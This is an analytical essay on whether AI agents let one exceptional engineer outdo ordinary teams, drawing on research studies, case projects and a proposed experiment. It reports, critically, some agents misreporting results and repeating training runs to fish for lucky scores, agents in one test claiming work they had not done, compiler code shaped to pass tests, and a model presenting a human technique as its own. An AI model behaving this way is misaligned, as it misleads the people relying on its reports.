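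Quispe and Xu worry most that developers may adopt an agent because of a project they have already chosen. A developer who decides to write an app in Rust, for example, may install Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust. The new language and the agent then appear together, although the agent didn't cause the choice of project. Activity rose slightly in the month before adoption, which is consistent with this explanation, and Quispe and Xu describe their findings as associations. Even if the project came first, the agent may have made it feasible, but the data can't show whether she would have managed without one or whether the code was any good. A single short script that packages a program may also count as a "new language".

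For the last test, Quispe and Xu divided developers by how active they had been and how many languages they had used, to see who added the most new languages.

| New languages in the month of adoption | Narrow range before | Wide range before |
|---|---|---|
| More active developers | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Less active developers | 2.4 | 1.0 |

As the model predicts, developers who had worked in few languages added two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had worked in many. Quispe and Xu had planned to use activity as a proxy for ability. By that measure, less able developers gained more, which contradicts the model, but Quispe and Xu don't trust this comparison because someone with a short public record has more languages that can count as new. Either way, these results don't suggest that only exceptional engineers widen their range.

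Wider range lets one person replace a small team. If a product needs four languages and each engineer knows one, it used to take four people. With agents, one of them can build it alone, so the burden of knowledge is less of an obstacle to working alone. But the four could always have built it together, so the claim that AI creates a new class of engineer depends much more on whether it extends what one engineer can think of.

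### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. The study recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Some wrote ideas, and some reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from. The AI system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

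An idea that sounds novel may still fail, so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an AI or a human. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average change in score from written idea to finished project.

| Measure | AI's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
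| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers of the written proposals expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI's apparent lead disappeared because the reviewers of the proposals had to guess how the experiments would turn out. An engineer's AI-assisted concept, however brilliant it seems, is therefore weak evidence until someone has built it.

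The two experiments also compared experts to a model working alone, so they can't show what an expert might think of with a model's help, which is what the claim about exceptional engineers depends on.

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser studied people writing very short stories rather than programs, and let some of them ask a language model for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with this help as more creative and better written, and the gain was largest for the less creative writers. But these stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided.

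That combination matters when a group tries to match one exceptional engineer, because the group depends on its best attempt. Suppose 100 engineers each propose a design, and the designs' quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose AI then improves everyone's design by half a standard deviation, but also makes the designs more alike, so that their quality has a correlation of 0.5 and the same overall spread. The best is then about 0.5 + √0.5 × 2.5 = 2.3 standard deviations above the old average, which is slightly worse than before, even though the average design is better.

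The numbers are invented, and Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were, not how good the best one was. A group could also avoid some of the sameness by using several different models, or by writing down its own ideas before asking them. Still, this sameness is one of the few reasons giving everyone AI could help an exceptional engineer keep her lead, but only if her own ideas remain different from the model's.

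### Agents that do the research themselves

The models in those experiments are now old, and they only proposed ideas. By 2026 an agent could think of a method, program it, run the experiments and write up the results.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers had described in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The discovery was a training technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

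GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, and the method seemed to be a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method produced none. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

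The standard was high. Researchers publish the techniques that worked, and most human teams would probably not have found this one in 3,000 hours of computing either. The models failed to match one particular success, but that doesn't show that they have worse ideas than an ordinary researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge an AI's research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. Claude had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed Claude's papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both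 clear rejections.

The agents' mistakes are more informative than their scores. With little human help, they handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computing and repeated equipment faults. They also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' original ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Reviews by other AI tools raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

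So the agents had reasonable ideas but were bad at judging which to pursue. Whether that counts as a lack of creativity depends partly on the definition, and the team disagreed about it, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the study's researchers. Some of the team thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. The study can't settle the matter because it covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

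*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger test, from October 2026, that included newer models. Nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Most of the 135 submissions failed basic integrity checks. Failures included 90 papers that did not match their own code and 68 that reported work the agent had not done. Even with lenient grading, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, came close to succeeding on only four of the 15 problems.

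Agents do much better when they can use a numerical score to check whether they are improving. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including training small language models faster. Anthropic had agents work on a similar problem, finding better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and measured success on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, AI can beat the experts without a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, describes an AI system whose code for predicting protein structures was more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The post contrasts such gains with deeper human contributions, such as Muon, a training method from October 2024 that cut the time to train a small language model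 by 21 percent.

### New mathematics from a single prompt

The evidence so far suggests that an engineer with good ideas would have little to fear from the models, but the results in mathematics are very different. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

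In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems in the release and settled special cases of another 27 percent. At least three of the results are important enough to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through many cases. Most are general proofs, and 42 percent come with a version that a proof checker has verified.

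The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that the papers contain new ideas, and in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with them once they understand them. Mathematicians advising the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Human specialists, some of them surely exceptional, had failed to solve these problems.

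AI may have done so well here and so badly on open-ended research because OpenAI's model is stronger than the others, because the tasks were different, or both. An open problem in mathematics already has an exact statement, and a proof is either right or wrong, so the task didn't require judging which question was worth asking or whether a result was interesting. The kind of task probably accounts for part of the difference in results, since GPT-6 Astra, another recent OpenAI model, did poorly on *Into the Unknown*'s problems in the same month.

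Some software problems, such as finding a faster sorting method or a smaller file format, resemble the mathematical ones because they have a clear goal and a program can test the result. The October papers suggest that a model may supply the idea for such problems. Deciding what a new product should do, or what design will still make sense after five years of additions, is more like the questions on which agents failed.

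### Is the ability in the person or the model?

These results make the new-class claim hard to defend. If AI lacks good ideas, people who have them become more valuable, because agents can quickly build whatever they think of. But those people already had the ideas, and once they explain them, ordinary engineers with the same agents may be able to build the product too. If AI supplies the ideas, a result far beyond any ordinary group may not need an exceptional person, because anyone with access to the model could ask for it.

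An ordinary company could afford to give a model problems like these. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. If failures cost as much as successes, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

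It could not have used the model, though, because OpenAI had not released it. While a model is unreleased, an average employee with access can do things that no group outside the company can, and might look to outsiders like a new class of engineer. The advantage comes from access, and it ends when others get the model or an equally good one.

Some results may need both an exceptional person and a capable model. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents proposed promising hypotheses and then dropped them. An expert watching them might have seen that one was worth pursuing. The expert might not have thought of it without the agent, and an ordinary engineer might not have recognized its value. This would be a case of AI extending what one person can conceive, but Kirgis and colleagues kept the experts out of the research, so their study can't show whether it happens.

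The next table gives invented chances of success at some difficult project for three different situations.

| Where the ability lies | Ordinary engineer without AI | Exceptional engineer without AI | Ordinary engineer with AI | Exceptional engineer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the person | 1% | 35% | 3% | 40% |
| In the model | 1% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| In the combination | 1% | 2% | 3% | 40% |

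The exceptional engineer with AI succeeds equally often in every row, so we can't infer from her success which row describes the world. Only the bottom row fits the claim that AI creates engineers who can do what no group of ordinary engineers could, and even there a large group might succeed.

### Tracing an idea

Agents leave records of what people asked and what the model answered, so it is often clear which abilities came from the person and which from the model. A useful record shows who chose the problem, who proposed the approach, and who recognised the answer. Recognition needs a separate entry because a person may choose among the model's answers. In *First Proof submissions*, an earlier set of attempts at research problems in mathematics, OpenAI says that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment".

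| Case | Who chose the problem | Who proposed the approach | Who or what recognised a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | The organisers | The model | People, for some problems |
| October mathematics papers | People | The model, in most cases | A proof checker, for 42% of the problems |
| Epoch AI's test | Epoch AI | The agent | A measured score |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The papers' original authors | The agent | The original authors, who rejected it |

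People chose the problem in every test. None of the tests examined that choice, though it may be where an exceptional engineer contributes most.

Such records can mislead. A long prompt may already contain the approach, and OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the model had on the rest. A model may also present someone else's idea as its own. When Epoch AI repeated its test with newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, GPT-6 Astra scored highest. It had partly rebuilt the humans' technique without mentioning them. An engineer working with Astra could easily have mistaken the result for a new invention.

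People who read the record must also judge whether an answer was original, and AI tools may be poor at judging originality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work finding that AI reviewers gave too much weight to technical correctness and too little to novelty, compared with experts.

The record shows what the engineer contributed, but not whether anyone else could have contributed it. For that, ordinary engineers have to try with the same model, the same budget and enough time. They could start with different amounts of the exceptional engineer's work:

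- One group learns only the general field and has to find a problem worth solving.
- Another gets the problem but not the approach.
- A third gets the problem and the approach.
- A fourth gets the problem and a set of finished candidates, including the right one, and has to pick it out.

Suppose 1 engineer in 20 succeeds when given only the problem, but 15 in 20 succeed when also given the exceptional engineer's approach. Then the approach was the scarce contribution. If 15 in 20 succeed with the problem alone, the exceptional engineer's achievement was thinking of the problem, because the model or almost any competent user could do the rest. That may still be very valuable to a company, but it's a different talent from building what others can't.

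The organisers would have to use a version of the model trained before the result became public, and keep it off the internet, or the model might reproduce the known answer. They should also allow for an advantage the original engineer lacked. People given a problem in a test usually guess that it has a solution, so they may keep going where she had to wonder whether to stop.

If all 20 engineers failed, that could show that an exceptional engineer is hard to replace with one ordinary engineer, but it would not show that no group could do it. The true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At that rate, five engineers working separately would have about an even chance that at least one of them succeeds.

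The result should also be dated, because newer models could change it. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on work like Epoch AI's test than models from a year earlier would have. If a project needs both an exceptional engineer and the best model available at the time, an ordinary engineer might be able to do it with a better model six months later. Repeating the trial with each new model would show how long the exceptional engineer's advantage lasts.

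## Judging cases of one engineer against a team

Nobody has yet given exceptional engineers and ordinary teams the same open-ended software problem and the same AI. The closest experiment compared individuals with pairs at Procter & Gamble, which makes household products.

### Individuals and pairs with the same AI

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues first reported the experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). They randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop in the summer of 2024, each individual or pair proposed a solution to a real problem in their part of the business. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then scored the proposals from 1 to 10, with more than three experts per proposal on average.

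The table uses figures from the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*. They show average quality in standard deviations above that of people who worked alone without AI.

| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality | Share in the top tenth of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
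| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did as well as a pair with AI, but pairs with AI wrote more of the best proposals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI and teamwork are especially powerful together. The evidence is weak. The percentages amount to about 19 top proposals from pairs with AI and 12 from individuals with AI, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time.

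A pair also uses twice as many people. If two individuals with AI work separately, the chance that at least one writes a top proposal is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8 percent, almost exactly the pairs' rate. So working together may have added nothing beyond a second attempt, except that the company didn't have to choose between two proposals.

Choosing the best idea is hard, though. Everyone in the experiment began with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, but people with AI did so only about 37 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people with AI were less critical because the AI tended to agree with them.

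The experiment is limited as evidence about engineers because the participants weren't chosen for being exceptional, a pair is a very small group, and the experts judged proposals instead of finished products. But it tested both individuals and pairs with AI, and the pairs produced at least as many of the best proposals. AI also made up for some missing experience. Employees who seldom worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs without AI that included someone who regularly did such work.

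### Amateurs who beat grandmasters

Strong chess players with computers can lose to weaker players with computers. This happened in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which people could form teams and use any computers they liked. Several grandmasters entered, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, argued in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books* that the amateurs had won because they directed their computers better, and that a good working method had mattered more than skill at chess.

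It was only one tournament, and chess suits this way of working because the computers could evaluate each possible move. Still, it suggests that the engineers who do best with agents may not be the ones who were best without them. If their advantage comes from a method, other engineers can copy it. In chess, the amateurs' kind of advantage didn't last, because programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little.

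### One engineer at a Brazilian bank

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to everyday software work. In August and September 2025, one engineer at the bank Itaú Unibanco built a system that lets people without an account sign documents electronically. Of the four AI agents that helped, one drew up requirements, another turned them into detailed specifications, and two wrote code. The engineer reviewed all code that contained business rules and let an agent handle routine parts by itself.

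The bank had planned to use four engineers for 18 weeks. The one engineer delivered all five features in nine weeks. This cost R$60,000 for staff and at most R$7,000 for AI tools, instead of R$492,000. The system went into use in October 2025, and Vilas Boas and colleagues report no defects after its release.

How much more productive this engineer was than the team depends heavily on the baseline:

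- Compared with the original plan, nine weeks of one engineer's time replaced 72, an advantage of 8 times.
- The same team had previously delivered four or five features every 12 weeks. At that rate, five features would have taken 48 to 60 weeks of engineers' time, so the advantage falls to between 5 and 7 times.
- The bank also scores the complexity of each piece of work. Vilas Boas and colleagues say that the time per point fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which is an advantage of about 4 times, but they call it a 51 percent reduction, which would be an advantage of only 2.
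- Elsewhere they give 2.20 as the number of points completed per hour. Each point would then have taken 0.46 hours, an advantage of 19 times.

They say the two throughput metrics measure different things, but that doesn't explain the 51 percent. The points are a doubtful measure anyway, because an AI assigns them and tends to give more for user interface work.

The engineer was also one of the study's authors, and no outsider audited the results. The bank's automatic checks recorded the quality figures, which managers could see. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank's rules didn't allow a feature to be released until they did, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The engineer also had some human help, such as an accessibility specialist who approved each feature.

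The case compares one engineer's work with the team's earlier projects, so it can't show what four engineers with the same agents would have done. Vilas Boas and colleagues credit the result largely to the engineer's experience, including four years with the bank's own systems. They don't recommend one-person teams as a general model, because a project stops if its only engineer leaves. They would prefer two engineers and a part-time product specialist, but they haven't tested that arrangement.

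### A web framework in a week

The best-known projects have no comparison group. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that this cost about $1,100 in AI use and that the new version, called vinext, covered 94 percent of what Next.js offers programmers. Teams at several companies, including one at Cloudflare, had tried something similar before, and he says none had managed it.

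A team had already built Next.js itself, although this case looks like one engineer succeeding where teams had failed. Faulkner attributes the difference from the earlier attempts to better AI, but he also names three other necessary conditions: thorough documentation, thousands of existing tests, and Vite, an established tool that provides much of the underlying functionality. The developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) made the same points as criticisms, and one said that "human-built Vite" was the real achievement.

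Faulkner made the decisions about design and priorities, and noticed when the AI was heading for a dead end. In *The Pulse*, Gergely estimates that AI made the work at least 100 times as fast, but he thinks such gains are limited to tasks where tests can show whether the result is correct. He also criticises Cloudflare for announcing that customers were already using vinext "in production" when its example was a test version of a government website.

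The tests checked whether vinext did what it should, but didn't cover everything it should prevent. Within days of the announcement, the security company Hacktron had examined the code with its own AI. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 problems that the AI found and a person confirmed, four of them critical. Hacktron sells such audits, but it reports that the problems were real enough for the project to fix them.

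The week produced an impressive but unfinished first version. *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta, a version for wider testing, came about 20 weeks later. Best of JS, a directory of web projects, carries a notice that vinext still can't replace Next.js in every application. The project is still active, though, unlike many quick experiments. Cloudflare's chief technology officer told LeadDev that it began as one, when its creator decided to see how far agents could get in a weekend.

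### A compiler by sixteen agents

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the programming language C. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and feedback that guided the agents.

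One of Carlini's ideas shows what a good engineer can add. The agents could share out hundreds of separate failing tests, but compiling the kernel was a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

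Adding agents had stopped helping until one person thought of a way to divide the work. The claim that AI tools create a new class of engineer depends on obstacles like this, but a team needs only one member to have such an idea. This idea also required a finished compiler to compare with, so it couldn't have helped anyone build the first compiler.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, studied the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and says he sees "nothing novel" in it. He found signs that the agents had designed parts of it to pass the tests, and expected it to do badly on programs the tests didn't cover. Carlini acknowledges that it can't replace a real compiler. Even at its best settings, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations switched off.

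Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first models in the Claude 4 series could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project. Most of the difference probably came from the model, because the same engineer was in charge each time, although his methods may have improved with practice.

### New products

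Copying an existing product doesn't show that an engineer thought of something new. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that three engineers at OpenAI started from scratch in August 2025, with Codex, the company's coding agent, writing every line. Five months later, the project had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people at the company had used the product.

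Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Like all such ratios, the estimate is weak because engineers working by hand would probably have written a much smaller program. The team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code, until it wrote its standards into the project as rules and set up regular Codex tasks to find violations and submit corrections.

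Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software. She found plenty in Lopopolo's account about keeping the code tidy but thought it lacked evidence that the team had verified what the product did. Lopopolo mentions agents that operate the product and record videos of their fixes, but he doesn't say what the product is, so outsiders can't check.

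The project is weak evidence for lone exceptional engineers because a team worked on it from the start. Throughput rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven, which surprised Lopopolo.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Yang described the system that places advertisements in ChatGPT, another product that Codex agents had built without human-written code. The title of InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) shows how much money such a product can involve. But advertising systems already existed, and much of this one's value presumably comes from the size of ChatGPT's audience.

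James Stryker has a better claim to have built something new by himself. In *5 Months Building With AI*, Stryker (2026) says he had designed physical products for more than 23 years but had never worked deeply on software. Using AI agents, he wrote DrawSolve, which turns a hand-drawn sketch into an engineering calculation. It has more than 300,000 lines of code and took him five months at over 100 hours a week, which is more hours than an ordinary working year.

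Stryker rarely had to correct the agents on familiar parts such as the login page and payments, but he had to correct them constantly on the new part at the centre of the program. They suggested elaborate designs without checking whether the information those designs needed existed. This suggests that the person matters most where there is nothing to copy. But Stryker contributed knowledge of physical engineering, and a company could put someone like him on a team with ordinary programmers. DrawSolve has also only just gone on sale, and nobody independent has confirmed its quality.

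Teams in ordinary companies can work quickly with agents too. In Software Architecture Gathering's talk *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (2026), an architect from the warehouse technology company Element Logic describes how six engineers rebuilt the core of the company's platform in June 2026. After four days they had a system that worked with a simulated warehouse. The architect had not believed this was possible, and still lists cost, readiness for real use and hasty design decisions as open problems.

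### The same questions for each case

The table compares the bank's system with the four best-documented projects. The answers about what an ordinary team could do are judgements, because nobody has tested them.

| Question | Bank's signature system | vinext | C compiler | OpenAI's internal product | DrawSolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it new, or a copy? | New features of a familiar kind, with detailed specifications | A copy, with the original's tests | A new version of a standard tool, with existing tests | New code, for an unnamed product | Partly new |
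| Had a team built the like before? | Yes, the same team had | Yes | Yes, several times | Unknown | Unknown for the whole product |
| Could an ordinary team with the same AI do it? | Probably, if it knew the bank's systems | Probably | Probably, with someone good at testing | Probably, since a team did it | Perhaps, with a specialist like Stryker |
| What did it cost? | At most R$67,000 | $1,100 and a week's work for the first version | $20,000 and part of a researcher's time | Three to seven engineers for five months, plus AI | One person's work for five very long months, plus AI |
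| Does it work, and is anyone maintaining it? | In use since October 2025 | In beta, with gaps, and maintained | Compiles Linux, but not for general use | In daily use in February 2026 | On sale since late 2026; too early to judge |
| Which similar attempts failed? | None reported | Several by teams, one of them at Cloudflare | Those with earlier Claude models | None reported | None reported |

None of the cases shows something that an ordinary team with the same AI could not do. The two that outsiders have examined most closely, vinext and the compiler, also most resemble existing software, partly because a copy is easier to check. Anyone can compare vinext with Next.js, but DrawSolve has no original to compare it with. Published success stories may therefore include few original achievements even if such achievements are common.

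### Attempts nobody hears about

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in because people rarely write about projects that failed. Suppose 10,000 ordinary engineers each try to build an ambitious product alone and 1 percent succeed, while 100 exceptional engineers try and 5 percent succeed. The exceptional engineers are five times as likely to succeed, but only 5 of them do, compared with 100 ordinary engineers. An interviewer who met all 105 might well describe them all as exceptional.

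To find the success rate, researchers need to list projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Demirer and colleagues came close by following new programs in app stores, and found that a growing share never reached even a modest audience. But their data leave out projects abandoned before publication. A company could fill that gap by registering each project built with agents on the day it starts, along with its aim, budget and number of people, and reporting on all of them a year later.

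### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would give exceptional engineers and ordinary teams the same problem, the same AI and the same deadline, and have people judge the results without knowing who produced them. The problem should have no existing product to copy and no ready-made tests. For example, participants could try to reduce missed appointments at small clinics. They would need perhaps three months, because the difficulties with vinext and OpenAI's internal product appeared only after the initial rapid coding.

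The experiment needs four groups:

- exceptional engineers working alone with AI
- teams of five ordinary engineers with AI
- sets of five ordinary engineers with AI who work separately, with each set then choosing its best result
- exceptional engineers working alone without AI

The third group is included because pairs in the Procter & Gamble study did no better than two separate attempts would have. The fourth shows whether AI was responsible for the exceptional engineers' results.

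The claim that AI tools create a new class of engineer is about ability, so testing it requires giving one engineer and a team the same deadline and the same total allowance for AI, with wages paid separately. If "the same budget" instead means the same total amount of money, wages included, a team of five has much less time than one engineer, and the experiment shows which is better value for money.

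Judges should see the working product but not the engineers' names or the history of the code. They might still infer that a product with many features came from a team, so the researchers should ask them to guess who built each one and report how often they were right. Expert ratings shouldn't be the only measure. Several clinics could use each product for a month, a security company could attack it, and an engineer who had no part in it could try to add a feature, which would show whether anyone else could maintain it.

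The number of entries needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. These figures give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Difference between two groups | Entries needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Average quality differs by 0.37 standard deviations, as it did between individuals with and without AI at Procter & Gamble | about 115 |
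| Average quality differs by 1 standard deviation | about 16 |
| 15% of one group and 7.7% of the other produce a top result | about 290 |
| 40% of one group and 3% of the other succeed | about 20 |

A stronger claim can be tested with fewer people because it implies a larger difference. If exceptional engineers with AI can do what no team of ordinary engineers can, comparing 20 of them with 20 teams of five should be enough to show it. That comparison would take 120 people and a combined 30 years of working time, which a large technology company could afford. Adding the other two groups would roughly double the cost.

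It takes many more teams to support the claim that no ordinary team could succeed. Even if 60 teams all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 5 percent. Researchers would also need to use several problems, since one person may happen to know a lot about clinics. Adding problems would require even more teams.

### Choosing the exceptional engineers

The researchers must choose the exceptional engineers before the experiment. Otherwise they could call whoever wins exceptional, and the claim could never fail.

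A single test is a poor way to choose the most productive programmer. Suppose a company times 1,000 programmers on one assignment, and they vary as much as those in Jørgensen's analysis. The fastest will typically look almost 7 times as productive as the median programmer but actually be only about 3.4 times as productive, because part of the lead is luck. If the company averages each programmer's results over ten assignments, the top scorer will be about 4.4 times as productive as the median, which is close to the best it could find among 1,000 people.

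Speed on set exercises is a different ability from the one in question, though, so the researchers could instead ask engineers at many companies to name a colleague who came up with a design nobody else on the team would have thought of. They should count only work from before November 2025, when agents became dependable, and look at the designs themselves, since an engineer can get a good reputation from being on a good team.

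This method would miss anyone who became exceptional only with AI, as the chess amateurs did with their computers. A qualifying round could find such people. The researchers would give 1,000 engineers agents and an open-ended problem, then test the best 20 on a different problem. If the 20 had mostly been lucky, their second results would be close to everyone else's.

The researchers should draw the ordinary engineers at random from many kinds of employer, because staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are unlikely to be typical. The researchers should also train everyone in the most effective known ways of working with agents. A random sample of 100 engineers has about a 5 percent chance of including someone with one-in-2,000 ability, so they should assess the ordinary engineers before the experiment starts, using the same methods as for the exceptional ones.

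That assessment would matter most if a team won because of one member's idea, since it would show whether the team had included an exceptional engineer.
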